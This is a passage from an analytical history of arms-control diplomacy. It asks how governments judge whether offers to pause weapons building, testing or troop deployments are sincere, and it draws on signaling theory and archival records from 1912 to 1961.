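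Sessen has to estimate these percentages by asking what each type would lose by pausing. A government that has just finished a series of weapons tests, as the Soviet Union had in March 1958, can lose little by pausing, whether or not it wants a lasting ban. A country whose power is growing can also lose little by showing restraint. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because early aggression could provoke stronger states into holding it back. He gives the example of China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation with American-led institutions was consistent with both peaceful aims and a plan to wait, so American observers could infer little from it.

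Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. They paired participants at random, gave each the payoffs of a willing or an unwilling player, and told them the odds that their partner was willing. Willing players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Players also said they trusted a partner more after a riskier gesture.

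Cooperation was still much less common than the model predicts. Even with high trust and the best size of first step, both players in willing pairs cooperated in the second round only 54% of the time. When a willing player should have risked cooperating first, 43% refused. Those who refused were also worse at guessing their partner's type. Kydd expected willing governments to find a way to reassure each other however little trust they started with, but in the experiment low trust made success much rarer. Experienced officials might do better than students, though Yoder and Haynes think this is far from obvious.

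### Paying now or tying one's hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A leader can sink costs by taking a loss immediately, whatever happens later, or tie their hands by arranging to take a loss only if they break their word. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the second idea to Schelling's work in the 1950s.

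Norra would sink costs by scrapping two half-built submarines. This would waste money whether or not Norra intended to stop building, but it would hurt more if Norra planned to use the submarines. Norra would tie its hands by passing a law that allows building to resume only after a referendum. The law would barely constrain Norra if it intended to stop.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledged that it was a puzzle why some real leaders bluff anyway.

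Tying hands is harder with a promise of restraint than with a threat. Yoder argues that voters may punish a president who backs down from a threat, but a hawkish public is unlikely to punish one who goes back to building weapons. In experiments he cites, the penalty for breaking a peaceful promise was either weaker than the penalty for abandoning a threat or absent. Allies might punish the president instead, but only if their support matters and they could realistically withdraw it.

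To be believed, a government that is willing to stop usually has to make a sacrifice up front, for example by cutting its forces or choosing less efficient weapons that are useful only for defence. These choices can leave it more exposed to its rival and to third countries. Even honest governments hesitate to make them, so a dishonest one can offer only small gestures without standing out, and the lack of a grand gesture is poor evidence of bad faith.

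Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes two further kinds of signal. One is a reducible cost, an expense that the sender can partly recover by keeping its word. Norra might convert a submarine yard to build ferries, which would pay off only if the halt lasted. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when low.

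There is some evidence that politicians understand such signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's kinds of signal, tying hands and sinking costs, changed how the members judged another country's resolve. But resolve is a willingness to fight, and the same politicians might be harder to convince that an enemy wants to stop.

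### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to build trust without first agreeing on a treaty. He called it GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

A government using GRIT announces a small conciliatory act in advance and explains that it is part of a deliberate policy. It carries out the act on schedule, whether or not its rival has promised anything, and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If not, the government keeps taking small steps for a while, to give the rival time to see that the first was not a trick.

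An unwilling rival could accept each concession and give nothing back. To limit this risk, Osgood proposed that no single step be large enough to endanger the country, which would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. If the rival tried to exploit a concession, he argued, the government should resist firmly, but no more than necessary, and then return to the policy of limited concessions.

This limits the damage a rival can do, but a gesture small enough to be safe may also be small enough to fake, which is the problem in the first row of the table of steps. A series of gestures can help. If a willing Norra is twice as likely as an unwilling one to take each of three steps, and each step is separate evidence, then a willing Norra is eight times as likely to take all three. Seeing all three would raise Sessen's estimate from 40% to 84%, as much as the single pause did. But if an unwilling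 Norra had decided from the start to take all three to set up a larger deception later, the second and third would add almost no evidence. Psychologists later tested GRIT in laboratory games.

Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Reagan administration's arms control agency, proposed a similar idea in *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984). Each side would take steps without signing anything, in the hope that the other would follow. An essay in The New York Review of Books objected that Adelman spent most of his article explaining why treaties were so hard to verify, then ignored the same difficulties when there was no treaty. It also asked why two governments that could follow parallel policies couldn't write them down. The essay suggested that arms control without agreements appealed to officials chiefly because it did not require a successful negotiation. A government can therefore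 take unilateral steps as a substitute for an agreement it does not want, as well as to reach one it does want.

### What inspection can reveal

If Norra offers to let inspectors into its shipyards, Sessen can test its sincerity more directly. Inspection removes the chance to cheat secretly, which is a loss only to a government that plans to cheat. Accepting inspection can therefore be a costly signal.

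Inspection also makes sincerity less important. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that neither side would need to trust the other if monitoring immediately exposed any cheating and the other side responded.

Detection has this effect only if a response follows. Adelman complained that when the Reagan administration accused Moscow of seven violations and probable violations in January 1984, the public and other governments barely reacted. One accusation concerned a radar several football fields long. By his account, the Soviet Union built it even though it must have known that the United States would see it.

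Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection can't always solve the problem, because inspectors may see more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack it. For an agreement to work, inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the agreement, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

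Suppose Sessen gains 4 from a hidden submarine if nobody finds it, but loses 1 if inspectors find it and the halt ends. If they would find it with probability q, Sessen's expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − q) − q, so cheating leaves it worse off only if q is above 80%. Inspectors who stay outside the yards would find the submarine only half the time. To do better, they would have to go inside, where they could also learn how to track Sessen's existing fleet. If Sessen thinks that would endanger the fleet, it will refuse to let them in, even if it wants the halt and does not intend to cheat.

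Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that, by their estimate, account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries:

- **Iraq after the Gulf War.** They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war in 2003.
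- **The great powers between the world wars.** Britain resisted general inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France refused to do without them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement covered large warships, which each side could count through espionage.
- **The Cold War.** Most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections in the rare cases where both thought the danger was mild.

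Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, since hawks in each country often opposed agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks had a strong case because each government refused the inspections that would have satisfied the other's hawks.

Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, especially from a secretive state. Suppose Sessen makes the offer, and Norra again starts with a 40% estimate that its rival is willing. If 70% of willing governments like Sessen and 90% of unwilling ones would refuse inspectors, a refusal lowers the estimate only to 34%. Accepting inspectors would raise it to 67%. A better test is to suggest a less intrusive method that would catch cheating just as reliably, because a government that fears spying has reason to welcome it, while one that plans to cheat has as much reason to object as before.

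Governments may also settle for limits on whatever is easiest to count. Adelman noted that the agreements of the 1970s limited fixed missile launchers, which both sides could see, although warheads mattered more. These limits encouraged each side to put several warheads on every missile. An offer to limit only visible weapons might come from a government that wants an enforceable agreement or from one that wants to keep building everything else.

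### Refusing, ignoring or accepting in detail

Sessen has to answer Norra before it knows whether the offer is sincere. It can refuse the offer, ignore it, or accept it in detail by naming dates, sites and inspectors, and then see what Norra does next.

| Sessen's answer | If Norra is sincere | If Norra wants a refusal | If Norra plans to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | Both lose the halt | Norra gets what it wanted | Sessen avoids the trap |
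| **Ignores the offer** | The offer probably lapses | Norra can present silence as a refusal | Sessen avoids the trap |
| **Accepts in detail** | The two sides can work towards a halt | Norra must find a way out or go ahead | Sessen is in danger if it stops before it can check |

Refusal protects Sessen from deception, but no one learns what Norra wanted. Silence is less useful to Norra if it was hoping for a clear no, and lets Sessen respond later. But silence can still do harm if Norra has already paused, because its president may be unable to defend a one-sided pause for long. If she resumes building, hawks in Sessen will say she never meant to stop.

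Sessen learns the most from a detailed acceptance. Sessen can reduce the danger by continuing to build until inspections begin and by starting with a step it could survive if Norra cheated.

The larger risk is that Norra will just keep talking. The New York Review essay quoted Henry Rowen, a former American intelligence official, who thought the country "could do worse than have four more years of palaver" while each side pursued its own programmes. The writer Irving Kristol was also content for the talks to drag on pointlessly, since that would dispose of arms control for the rest of Reagan's term. If Norra's officials think the same way, they can answer every detailed acceptance with another question. Sessen needs a deadline, after which it will treat further delay as a refusal and say publicly what it had agreed to.

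Sessen's own public may make that deadline hard to keep. Adelman warned that Americans had come to judge presidents by whether they reached an arms control agreement, which tempted presidents to accept a bad one. He cited Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, who thought the country would never get a good agreement unless it was fully prepared to live without one.

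## Offers to pause or disarm, 1912–1961: what the archives show

The motives of Norra's president are invented for the example. To learn the motives of real governments, historians must turn to private papers. Some of the papers on offers that the great powers made between 1912 and 1961 are now open.

### Churchill's naval holiday

On 18 March 1912 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that he expected Germany to start three large warships in 1913 and Britain to start five in reply. He offered to pause British building for a year if Germany did the same. In Manchester in October 1913 he made the offer again, proposing that Britain put off four ships for twelve months if Germany put off two.

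Many Germans saw the offer as an attempt to make British superiority permanent. The Kaiser sent word that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Germany kept to its building programme, and the proposed pause never took place.

The offer also helped Churchill at home. He was asking Parliament for more and more money for the navy, and many in his own Liberal Party wanted to spend it on social reform. A German refusal would help him answer them. The best private evidence that he wanted more than a refusal comes from May 1914, when he wrote to the prime minister and the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, asking to meet Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy. He wanted to discuss the naval holiday and to let each country's naval attachés visit the other's shipyards. Grey discouraged the trip.

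If Churchill had only wanted applause, he would have had little reason to seek that meeting or to open his own yards. The naval holiday therefore looks more like a sincere offer with little chance of success than one made to be refused, although a letter from 1914 is weaker evidence of what he wanted in 1912.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, proposed an international authority to take over every technology needed to make an atomic bomb. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, which included the clause on the veto that Nogee later called a "joker". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

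Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first and inspection later. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months.

Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, sees "every sign" that Washington meant its plan seriously, and treats many of Moscow's Cold War disarmament offers as propaganda aimed at Western voters. Ford points out that American planners took up the idea before the disarmament movement had much political influence. That timing makes it harder to explain the plan as a show for the public. Nogee, however, thought that public fear of the bomb was already putting pressure on both governments.

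Private American records are consistent with a sincere offer on terms that suited the United States. President Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. The Baruch Plan put disarmament last for the same reason. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that he had thought Baruch's clause on punishment almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. That forecast is also consistent with a sincere offer that had little chance of success, and Baruch, not Acheson, insisted on the clause.

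The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb. If the United States had accepted Gromyko's terms, it would have had to give up its atomic weapons within three months, with no one in place to check whether the Soviet project had stopped too. Stalin had good reason to want the Americans to carry out their half of the bargain. Historians would have to look in Soviet papers to learn whether he would have carried out his own. A United Nations commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

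### May 1955: Moscow accepts Western terms

In early 1955 five governments were discussing disarmament in a United Nations subcommittee in London. By March the Soviet and Western plans both opened with a freeze on forces and spending, followed by troop cuts in two stages. On 10 May Moscow accepted the Western troop ceilings but attached a condition about foreign bases. It also proposed an end to nuclear tests, and control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields to give warning of a surprise attack. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said it all looked too good to be true.

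Washington did not take up the offer. On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, told the subcommittee that the United States now placed a reservation on every position it had taken there before the Geneva summit in July. The reservation withdrew the terms Moscow had just moved towards.

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. In his terms, the two governments were playing Deadlock, a game in which at least one side would rather see both arm than both stop. Reassurance cannot produce an agreement in Deadlock, because that side would refuse even if it trusted the other. Osgood's small steps would therefore have failed in 1955. Evangelista thought the explanation lay more in the political coalitions inside each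 country than in the suspicions of individual leaders.

*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of Cold War nuclear diplomacy, quotes the minutes of a February 1955 National Security Council meeting at which Eisenhower said that talk of disarmament reminded him of Carthage. The Carthaginians gave up their arms on a Roman promise and were then attacked. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet army cheaply, and worried that a disarmament conference would reduce the American lead in them.

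The American withdrawal can be read more charitably. The Soviet proposal itself acknowledged that a government might hide nuclear weapons from any inspectors, so an administration that had supported disarmament on condition of reliable inspection could honestly conclude that the old terms no longer worked. The troop figures also dated from the Truman administration, so their withdrawal is better evidence of what Eisenhower's officials wanted in 1955 than of what Truman's officials wanted in 1952. But if Evangelista is right about the documents, better inspection would not have been enough to persuade Washington.

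He had much less evidence about Soviet motives. His sources included the memoir of a Soviet diplomat who had defected, a Yugoslav ambassador's diary and the transcript of Khrushchev's tape-recorded reminiscences. By May 1956, Moscow had announced two rounds of cuts to its own troops, which is consistent with a real wish for smaller armies but does not show whether Soviet leaders expected NATO to give up its bases.

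### Open Skies

At Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph those establishments from the air. The aim was to make a surprise attack harder to prepare.

The idea came from a panel of eleven specialists who met at Quantico, Virginia, in June. McDonnell says their task was to find "methods of exploiting Communist bloc vulnerabilities" before the summit, which sounds more like a search for propaganda than for an agreement. Eisenhower's conduct in Geneva also suggests this. Over lunch on 20 July he asked Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and his wartime ally, whether inspection of airfields, bombers and missile factories would be possible, and Zhukov agreed in principle. Eisenhower did not mention inspection from the air. McDonnell thinks he probably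 left it out on purpose, so that the Soviet Union would seem to reject something it had just favoured.

McDonnell nevertheless considers the offer sincere, as do several other historians. At breakfast that same day, Eisenhower had told British leaders that the United States would lose nothing from mutual flights, because the Russians already knew where its bases were. The Americans knew much less about Soviet bases and could have used the photographs to choose nuclear targets. Eisenhower therefore stood to gain more if the Soviets accepted than if they refused, which counts in favour of his sincerity.

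Khrushchev rejected the plan at the buffet dinner that evening. He said it would only let the intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and Zhukov now agreed with him. The plan also left out the territory of America's NATO allies, where many of the bases that worried Moscow stood. Washington sent a detailed written version on 30 August, and Moscow rejected that too.

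McDonnell quotes no adviser who predicted a refusal, but the panel's brief and the lunch with Zhukov show Americans preparing to benefit from one. If they expected a refusal, the offer had little chance of success but would bring them a lot of good publicity when it failed.

### The Soviet test halt of March 1958

Western officials had considered using a test moratorium as a bluff well before Moscow announced one. In the autumn of 1954 the British diplomat Harold Caccia, on behalf of Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden, suggested to the Americans that the West could propose a moratorium to Moscow. He told them the offer would bring a propaganda advantage with no risk that Moscow would accept. Washington studied the idea and decided against it.

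Eisenhower's interest in a nuclear test moratorium was mixed. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003), quotes him telling the National Security Council in May 1954 that a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". He complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Yet the collection also describes him as personally interested in ending tests but reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to continue them.

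On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped all nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Four days later, in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, Khrushchev (1958) told the Chinese premier that the Soviet Union would no longer consider itself bound if the other two went on testing. The letter follows the public argument closely, so it gives little sign of what Khrushchev privately expected.

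Nogee noticed that the Soviet halt fell between a Soviet series of tests and an American one. Washington had announced its series long before, so Moscow had in effect promised to stop testing unless the United States held tests that Moscow already knew were coming.

Many in the West called this propaganda. *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move*, a news report of 1 April, said that London's *Daily Sketch* ran the headline "K's (Khrushchev's) Big April First Trick", but that other British papers wanted to accept the offer. *Nuclear Tests* (1958), an editorial in New Zealand's *The Press*, judged that Moscow cared more about the political value of the halt than about fallout or the arms race. It added that Western governments had long offered to end tests, but only if bomb production ended too, which Moscow refused. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958),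 Eisenhower complained that Moscow had promised in "bold headlines" not to test and added in "small type" that it might.

The US government had considered a halt of its own only days earlier. At a meeting on 24 March, officials had two papers on testing before them and adopted neither. Andrew Goodpaster's *Memorandum for the Record* notes that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, phoned the White House the next day to report that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles now agreed with him. The Central Intelligence Agency had been expecting a Soviet announcement for months.

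### How a suspect offer became a pause

Eisenhower's reply of 8 April included a complaint and an offer to work with the Soviet Union on the technical problems of checking a test ban. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange describes a phone call the day before, in which Eisenhower liked his press secretary's idea of a United Nations conference partly because it might "make Khrushchev squirm". The American side, too, was looking for offers that would embarrass its rival, although it left the conference proposal out of the letter.

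Khrushchev agreed to the technical talks. Experts from East and West met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

Meanwhile, American officials disagreed over who would gain from a halt. In March Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, expected further testing to narrow the American lead, but he still thought a moratorium would put the United States at a "distinct disadvantage" unless it was part of a wider, inspected agreement. James Killian, the president's science adviser, argued that a pause would favour the side that was ahead. Dulles was thinking about opinion abroad. He wrote to Eisenhower on 30 April that as long as the United States insisted on testing, opposition to its position protected Moscow from pressure to accept American proposals.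 In another memorandum he recommended announcing that the United States was ready for an inspected halt, to help in "regaining the initiative in the disarmament field".

Eisenhower made his decision on 18 August and announced four days later that the United States would stop nuclear testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did, and that talks on a permanent ban would open on 31 October. He had prepared for the pause as Moscow had. On 10 July he told Dulles that a political decision to stop was probably coming soon, so the Atomic Energy Commission should add any tests it really needed to the series under way, according to Joseph Greene's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958).

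| Announcement | What that side had just done | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 31 March 1958: it has stopped, and the others should too | Finished an unusually intense series | Tested 17 times in September and October |
| United States, 22 August 1958: it will stop for a year if the others do | Finished a series enlarged in expectation of a halt | Ran another series until the end of October |

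The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, and Eisenhower chose to overlook it. After that none of the three powers carried out a known nuclear explosion for nearly three years.

### What the timing proves

Both governments announced a halt just after finishing a series of tests, when they had the least to lose by stopping. Eisenhower remarked that the rush before the deadline had produced "more testing than thinking". Anyone who takes the timing as proof that Khrushchev was insincere in March must conclude the same about Eisenhower in August.

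The escape clause is a better reason for suspicion. It released Moscow from its pledge as soon as the Americans went ahead with their announced tests, so Moscow gave up almost nothing by making the March offer. But a Soviet leadership that sincerely wanted a three-power ban would also have refused to stop testing while its rivals continued.

A cable from October gives a more direct view of Soviet aims. In it, the Chinese Embassy in the Soviet Union (1958) told Beijing what Gromyko, by then foreign minister, had just said to its ambassador. Moscow was publicly demanding a permanent ban and opposing the Western terms, but it had secretly decided to accept a five-year halt if necessary, provided it could first match the number of tests the United States and Britain had carried out since 31 March. Gromyko added that Moscow would not reveal this "card" for the time being.

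Dulles was guessing at the same thing from outside. On 28 October, the date of the cable, he remarked that the Soviets appeared to be taking a new look at their position, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958). He also passed on a theory, reported in Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*, that Moscow had lost interest after learning in Geneva how far behind it was. The cable supports part of this. Moscow did want to catch up in the number of tests before it stopped, but it was then ready to stop for five years, while Eisenhower had offered only one. Gromyko was speaking to an ally that hoped to build its own bomb, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Moscow's willingness to compromise.

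Moscow made a sacrifice for the talks in June 1959, when it declined for the time being to give China the sample atomic bomb and design data it had asked for. In *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), Soviet leaders said the West might use the transfer as a reason to wreck the negotiations. They claimed to be doing all they could to reach a ban. The letter was secret, so they cannot have written it to impress Western voters. They may have had other reasons for keeping the bomb from Beijing, and the talks gave them a respectable excuse. They also looked forward to the credit for a ban, which they called a "great victory for the socialist camp".

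The private record therefore supports a narrower conclusion than either side's public claims. By the autumn of 1958, Moscow seems to have wanted a pause once it had drawn level in the number of tests. It may still have made the March announcement expecting the Americans to refuse. McDonnell finds it puzzling that the side behind in the technology proposed the freeze, and has no explanation.

### How both sides came to want a way out

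The pause in testing continued after American hopes of making it permanent had faded. By January 1959, data from the last American tests suggested that underground explosions were much harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought, with a detection threshold of about 20 kilotons instead of five. Burr and Montford note that this finding later turned out to be wrong, but at the time it led Washington to demand more inspections on Soviet soil.

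At a White House meeting on 12 February 1959, someone asked whether the aim in Geneva was an agreement or a propaganda victory. Douglas Dillon of the State Department answered that the United States had originally wanted an agreement if Moscow would accept inspection. He said it now believed Moscow would not, so propaganda had "moved into the ascendency" and the task was to avoid blame for failure. McDonnell prints the exchange, which is unusually clear evidence that a government had stopped believing a negotiation would succeed while its delegates continued it.

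Both sides still made concessions. In April 1959 Washington offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere only, which Khrushchev called "deceptive to the world". He then offered to accept a limited number of inspections each year, an idea he took from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. That autumn Eisenhower proposed new technical talks on the detection problem. He assumed that Moscow would refuse, perhaps opening the way to a narrower ban. Moscow accepted, to his surprise, but the talks failed. McDonnell writes that the Soviet scientists had instructions to dispute or ignore evidence that supported intrusive inspection.

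Neither side was open about everything it did. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said the United States was free to test but would continue to abstain. He had already approved a series of experiments for January with nuclear yields below that of a pound of TNT. McDonnell is unsure of their purpose but thinks such experiments at least violated the spirit of the pause.

By the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed on the outline of a treaty. It would ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend without inspection while they worked on ways to detect them. Khrushchev wanted that suspension to last four or five years, and Eisenhower wanted two. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit that might have settled the remaining questions collapsed.

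John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961 hoping to revive the talks. American intelligence told him in April that the Soviet Union had probably not been testing in secret, because exposure would do it too much harm. But at their meeting in Vienna in June, Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year and renewed his threats over West Berlin. Back in Washington, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to break off the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible".

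A memorandum of 8 June between Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and the American ambassador in Moscow suggested that the West could immediately propose a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water. The Soviet Union would then have to turn down a reasonable proposal, and would take the blame if it tested in the atmosphere. The memorandum also considered how to handle the news if the United States itself resumed testing.

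Khrushchev decided in July to end the moratorium, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and tested on 1 September, two weeks before the United States began underground tests. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had urged Khrushchev to keep the pause. Khrushchev answered that the tests were needed to show the United States that it could not intimidate the Soviet Union, according to von Hippel (2017). Burr and Montford add that the Soviet military had been pressing him to resume.

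The resumption does not prove that the original offer was insincere, since Khrushchev attributed the resumption to a quarrel with Washington that had grown much worse since 1958. American plans to leave the pause are likewise weak evidence of what Eisenhower wanted when he joined it. On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The memorandum of June 1961 had recommended nearly the same terms in order to make Moscow look at fault.

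### Missing papers

The American files for these years include minutes, phone calls and cabinet-level arguments, though some material has been withheld or lost. In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to declassify much of a memorandum on disarmament that the defense secretary had sent to Eisenhower in June 1955, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989. State Department historians could not find either draft of Eisenhower's reply to Khrushchev in April 1958.

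Soviet evidence on the halt is much thinner, and much of it survives because Soviet leaders shared it with others. The cable about Gromyko's fallback and Khrushchev's letter to Zhou both come from Chinese files. In his memoirs, Khrushchev gives a candid reason for refusing inspectors, who "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument about the dangers of inspection, but he wrote it years later with his own reputation in mind.

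Even Soviet insiders often knew little. In 1958 Sakharov asked Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet nuclear programme, to take his case against further testing to Khrushchev. Kurchatov travelled to Yalta, where Khrushchev was on holiday, and failed to persuade him. Sakharov writes in his memoirs that he never learned the details of their conversation (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023).

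The most useful missing document would be a record of what Soviet leaders expected to do if the United States cancelled its spring tests and joined their halt at once. They could have kept to the halt while they were behind, or found a reason to resume testing. Historians face the same question about Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 test halt. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2019) suggests that Khrushchev's halt may have partly inspired it.

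## Offers of mutual troop withdrawal, 1952–1988

A government can usually resume weapons tests after suspending them, as both superpowers did in 1961, but it may be unable to send an army back after bringing it home, and the allies it leaves behind may fall. Governments discussing a mutual withdrawal therefore argue about which of them could return more easily and whose allies would survive.

### Stalin's note on Germany

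In early 1952 American, British, French and Soviet troops were stationed in Germany, which had been two states since 1949. The Western powers were preparing to end their occupation of West Germany and bring its soldiers into a European Defence Community, a planned Western European army tied to NATO. On 10 March Gromyko, then Soviet deputy foreign minister, handed Western diplomats in Moscow a proposal that would have stopped these plans.

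The U.S. State Department's *The Soviet Ministry for Foreign Affairs to the Embassy* sets out the Soviet terms for Germany. Germany would be reunified within the borders set at Potsdam in 1945. All occupying forces would leave within a year of a peace treaty taking effect, and all foreign bases would close. Germany could have its own army, but could not join an alliance directed against any country that had fought it in the war. An all-German government would help write the treaty, though Moscow did not explain how Germans would choose it.

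The Western powers answered that free elections had to come first and that the new government had to be free to choose its allies. In its reply of 25 March, reprinted by GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, the United States also objected to a German national army and defended the plan for a European one. The two sides exchanged notes until the autumn but never held talks.

Historians have argued ever since whether the West missed a chance to reunify Germany. Wilfried Loth holds that Stalin really wanted a neutral Germany and would have let its people vote freely. Gerhard Wettig, who examined Soviet foreign ministry files in 1993, concluded that Moscow was trying to turn West Germans against their chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. Peter Ruggenthaler sided with Wettig in *Stalins großer Bluff* (2007), after studying the papers of Vyacheslav Molotov, who supervised Soviet foreign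 policy at the time. A Russian archive had opened the papers in 2004.

The idea of proposing neutrality seems to have come from East Berlin. In February 1951 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, told Molotov that the movement for neutrality in West Germany was worth exploiting because it hindered rearmament. He reported that Walter Ulbricht, the East German communist leader, had suggested that Moscow propose neutrality in order to expose the "American warmongers". Vyshinsky expected the Western governments to oppose neutrality in any case. Ulbricht is unlikely to have suggested the plan if he had expected to lose East Germany as a result.

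On 3 March 1952 Gromyko recommended sending the note before the Western powers could publish their own treaty with West Germany, writing that this would further "complicate" their position. Ruggenthaler treats this as strong evidence of a bluff. Rolf Steininger, in his review of the book, *Rezension Peter Ruggenthaler (Hrsg.), Stalins großer Bluff*, answers that half a sentence is too little evidence for that, since the note would have complicated the West's position whether or not the offer was sincere. He is right about that sentence, because an official who wanted a neutral Germany would also have welcomed trouble among those who opposed one.

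Soviet plans for responding to an acceptance are more revealing. In the summer of 1951, Mikhail Gribanov, who ran the Foreign Ministry's German department, drafted an appeal to Bonn for talks between the two German states. He expected Bonn to refuse. If it accepted, he advised, the East should demand negotiations on election procedure, to which Bonn would not agree. His plan to avoid following through on an acceptance suggests that he meant the offer to be refused. But he was a department head writing about an earlier and smaller proposal, so his advice does not establish what Stalin wanted in March 1952.

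Another document is weaker evidence than it first appears. On 31 October 1951 the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, told the East Germans that publishing a draft election law might give Bonn an excuse to reject a joint conference. Ruggenthaler thinks the Politburo wanted to ensure that rejection. But it could equally have been warning the East Germans to save the draft for the conference, so that Bonn would have no excuse.

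Days before the note went out, Molotov crossed out a passage promising an all-German government based on free elections. Loth believes that Stalin had added it. Ruggenthaler sees the deletion as strong evidence against Soviet sincerity, because the West would have found an offer with that promise much harder to refuse. The deletion is also hard to explain if Moscow cared only about publicity, since free elections were popular in Germany. Perhaps Molotov feared that the West would accept. He may also have been saving a concession for later, as Moscow did bring up elections in its second note, on 9 April.

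Other evidence suggests that Soviet officials considered real negotiations possible. In January 1952 Gromyko opposed an East German plan to publish a full draft treaty, partly because it would restrict Moscow in "possible negotiations" with the West. The Norwegian historian Stein Bjørnstad, who also did research in the ministry's archive, concluded that Moscow had not decided whether its initiative was a serious offer or propaganda.

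The most direct testimony is third-hand. In an afterword to the memoirs of Vladimir Semyonov, the Soviet political adviser in East Berlin, a younger diplomat, Yuli Kvitsinsky, repeated a story that Semyonov had guaranteed to Stalin that the West would refuse. Kvitsinsky added that several Politburo members had thought the offer too risky. No minutes exist to confirm the story, but it fits what Soviet intelligence was reporting. Moscow had an agent in contact with the French foreign ministry's press office and was reading some of the ministry's telegrams, and these showed that Washington intended to press ahead with West German rearmament.

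Steininger concludes from British and American files that the Western governments, after some hesitation, came to believe that Stalin was serious, but still preferred a divided Germany with its western half on their side. In the spring Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, wanted to propose four-power talks that would force the Soviets to reveal their intentions. Officials had even tentatively scheduled all-German elections for November. Adenauer objected and Acheson dropped the idea, so nobody ever tested the offer by accepting it in detail.

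Three days after Stalin's note, the Western powers made their own withdrawal offer, a "short treaty" under which all four occupying armies would leave Austria. Ruggenthaler says they worded it so that Moscow would never agree, and Steininger calls it pure propaganda. The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to forgo reparations and did not promise Austrian neutrality. Ruggenthaler takes Moscow's failure to respond as a further sign that it was not serious about Germany, because a sincere government could have proved its good will in Austria first. Steininger sees no reason why Moscow should have opened a second diplomatic front by answering a Western publicity stunt.

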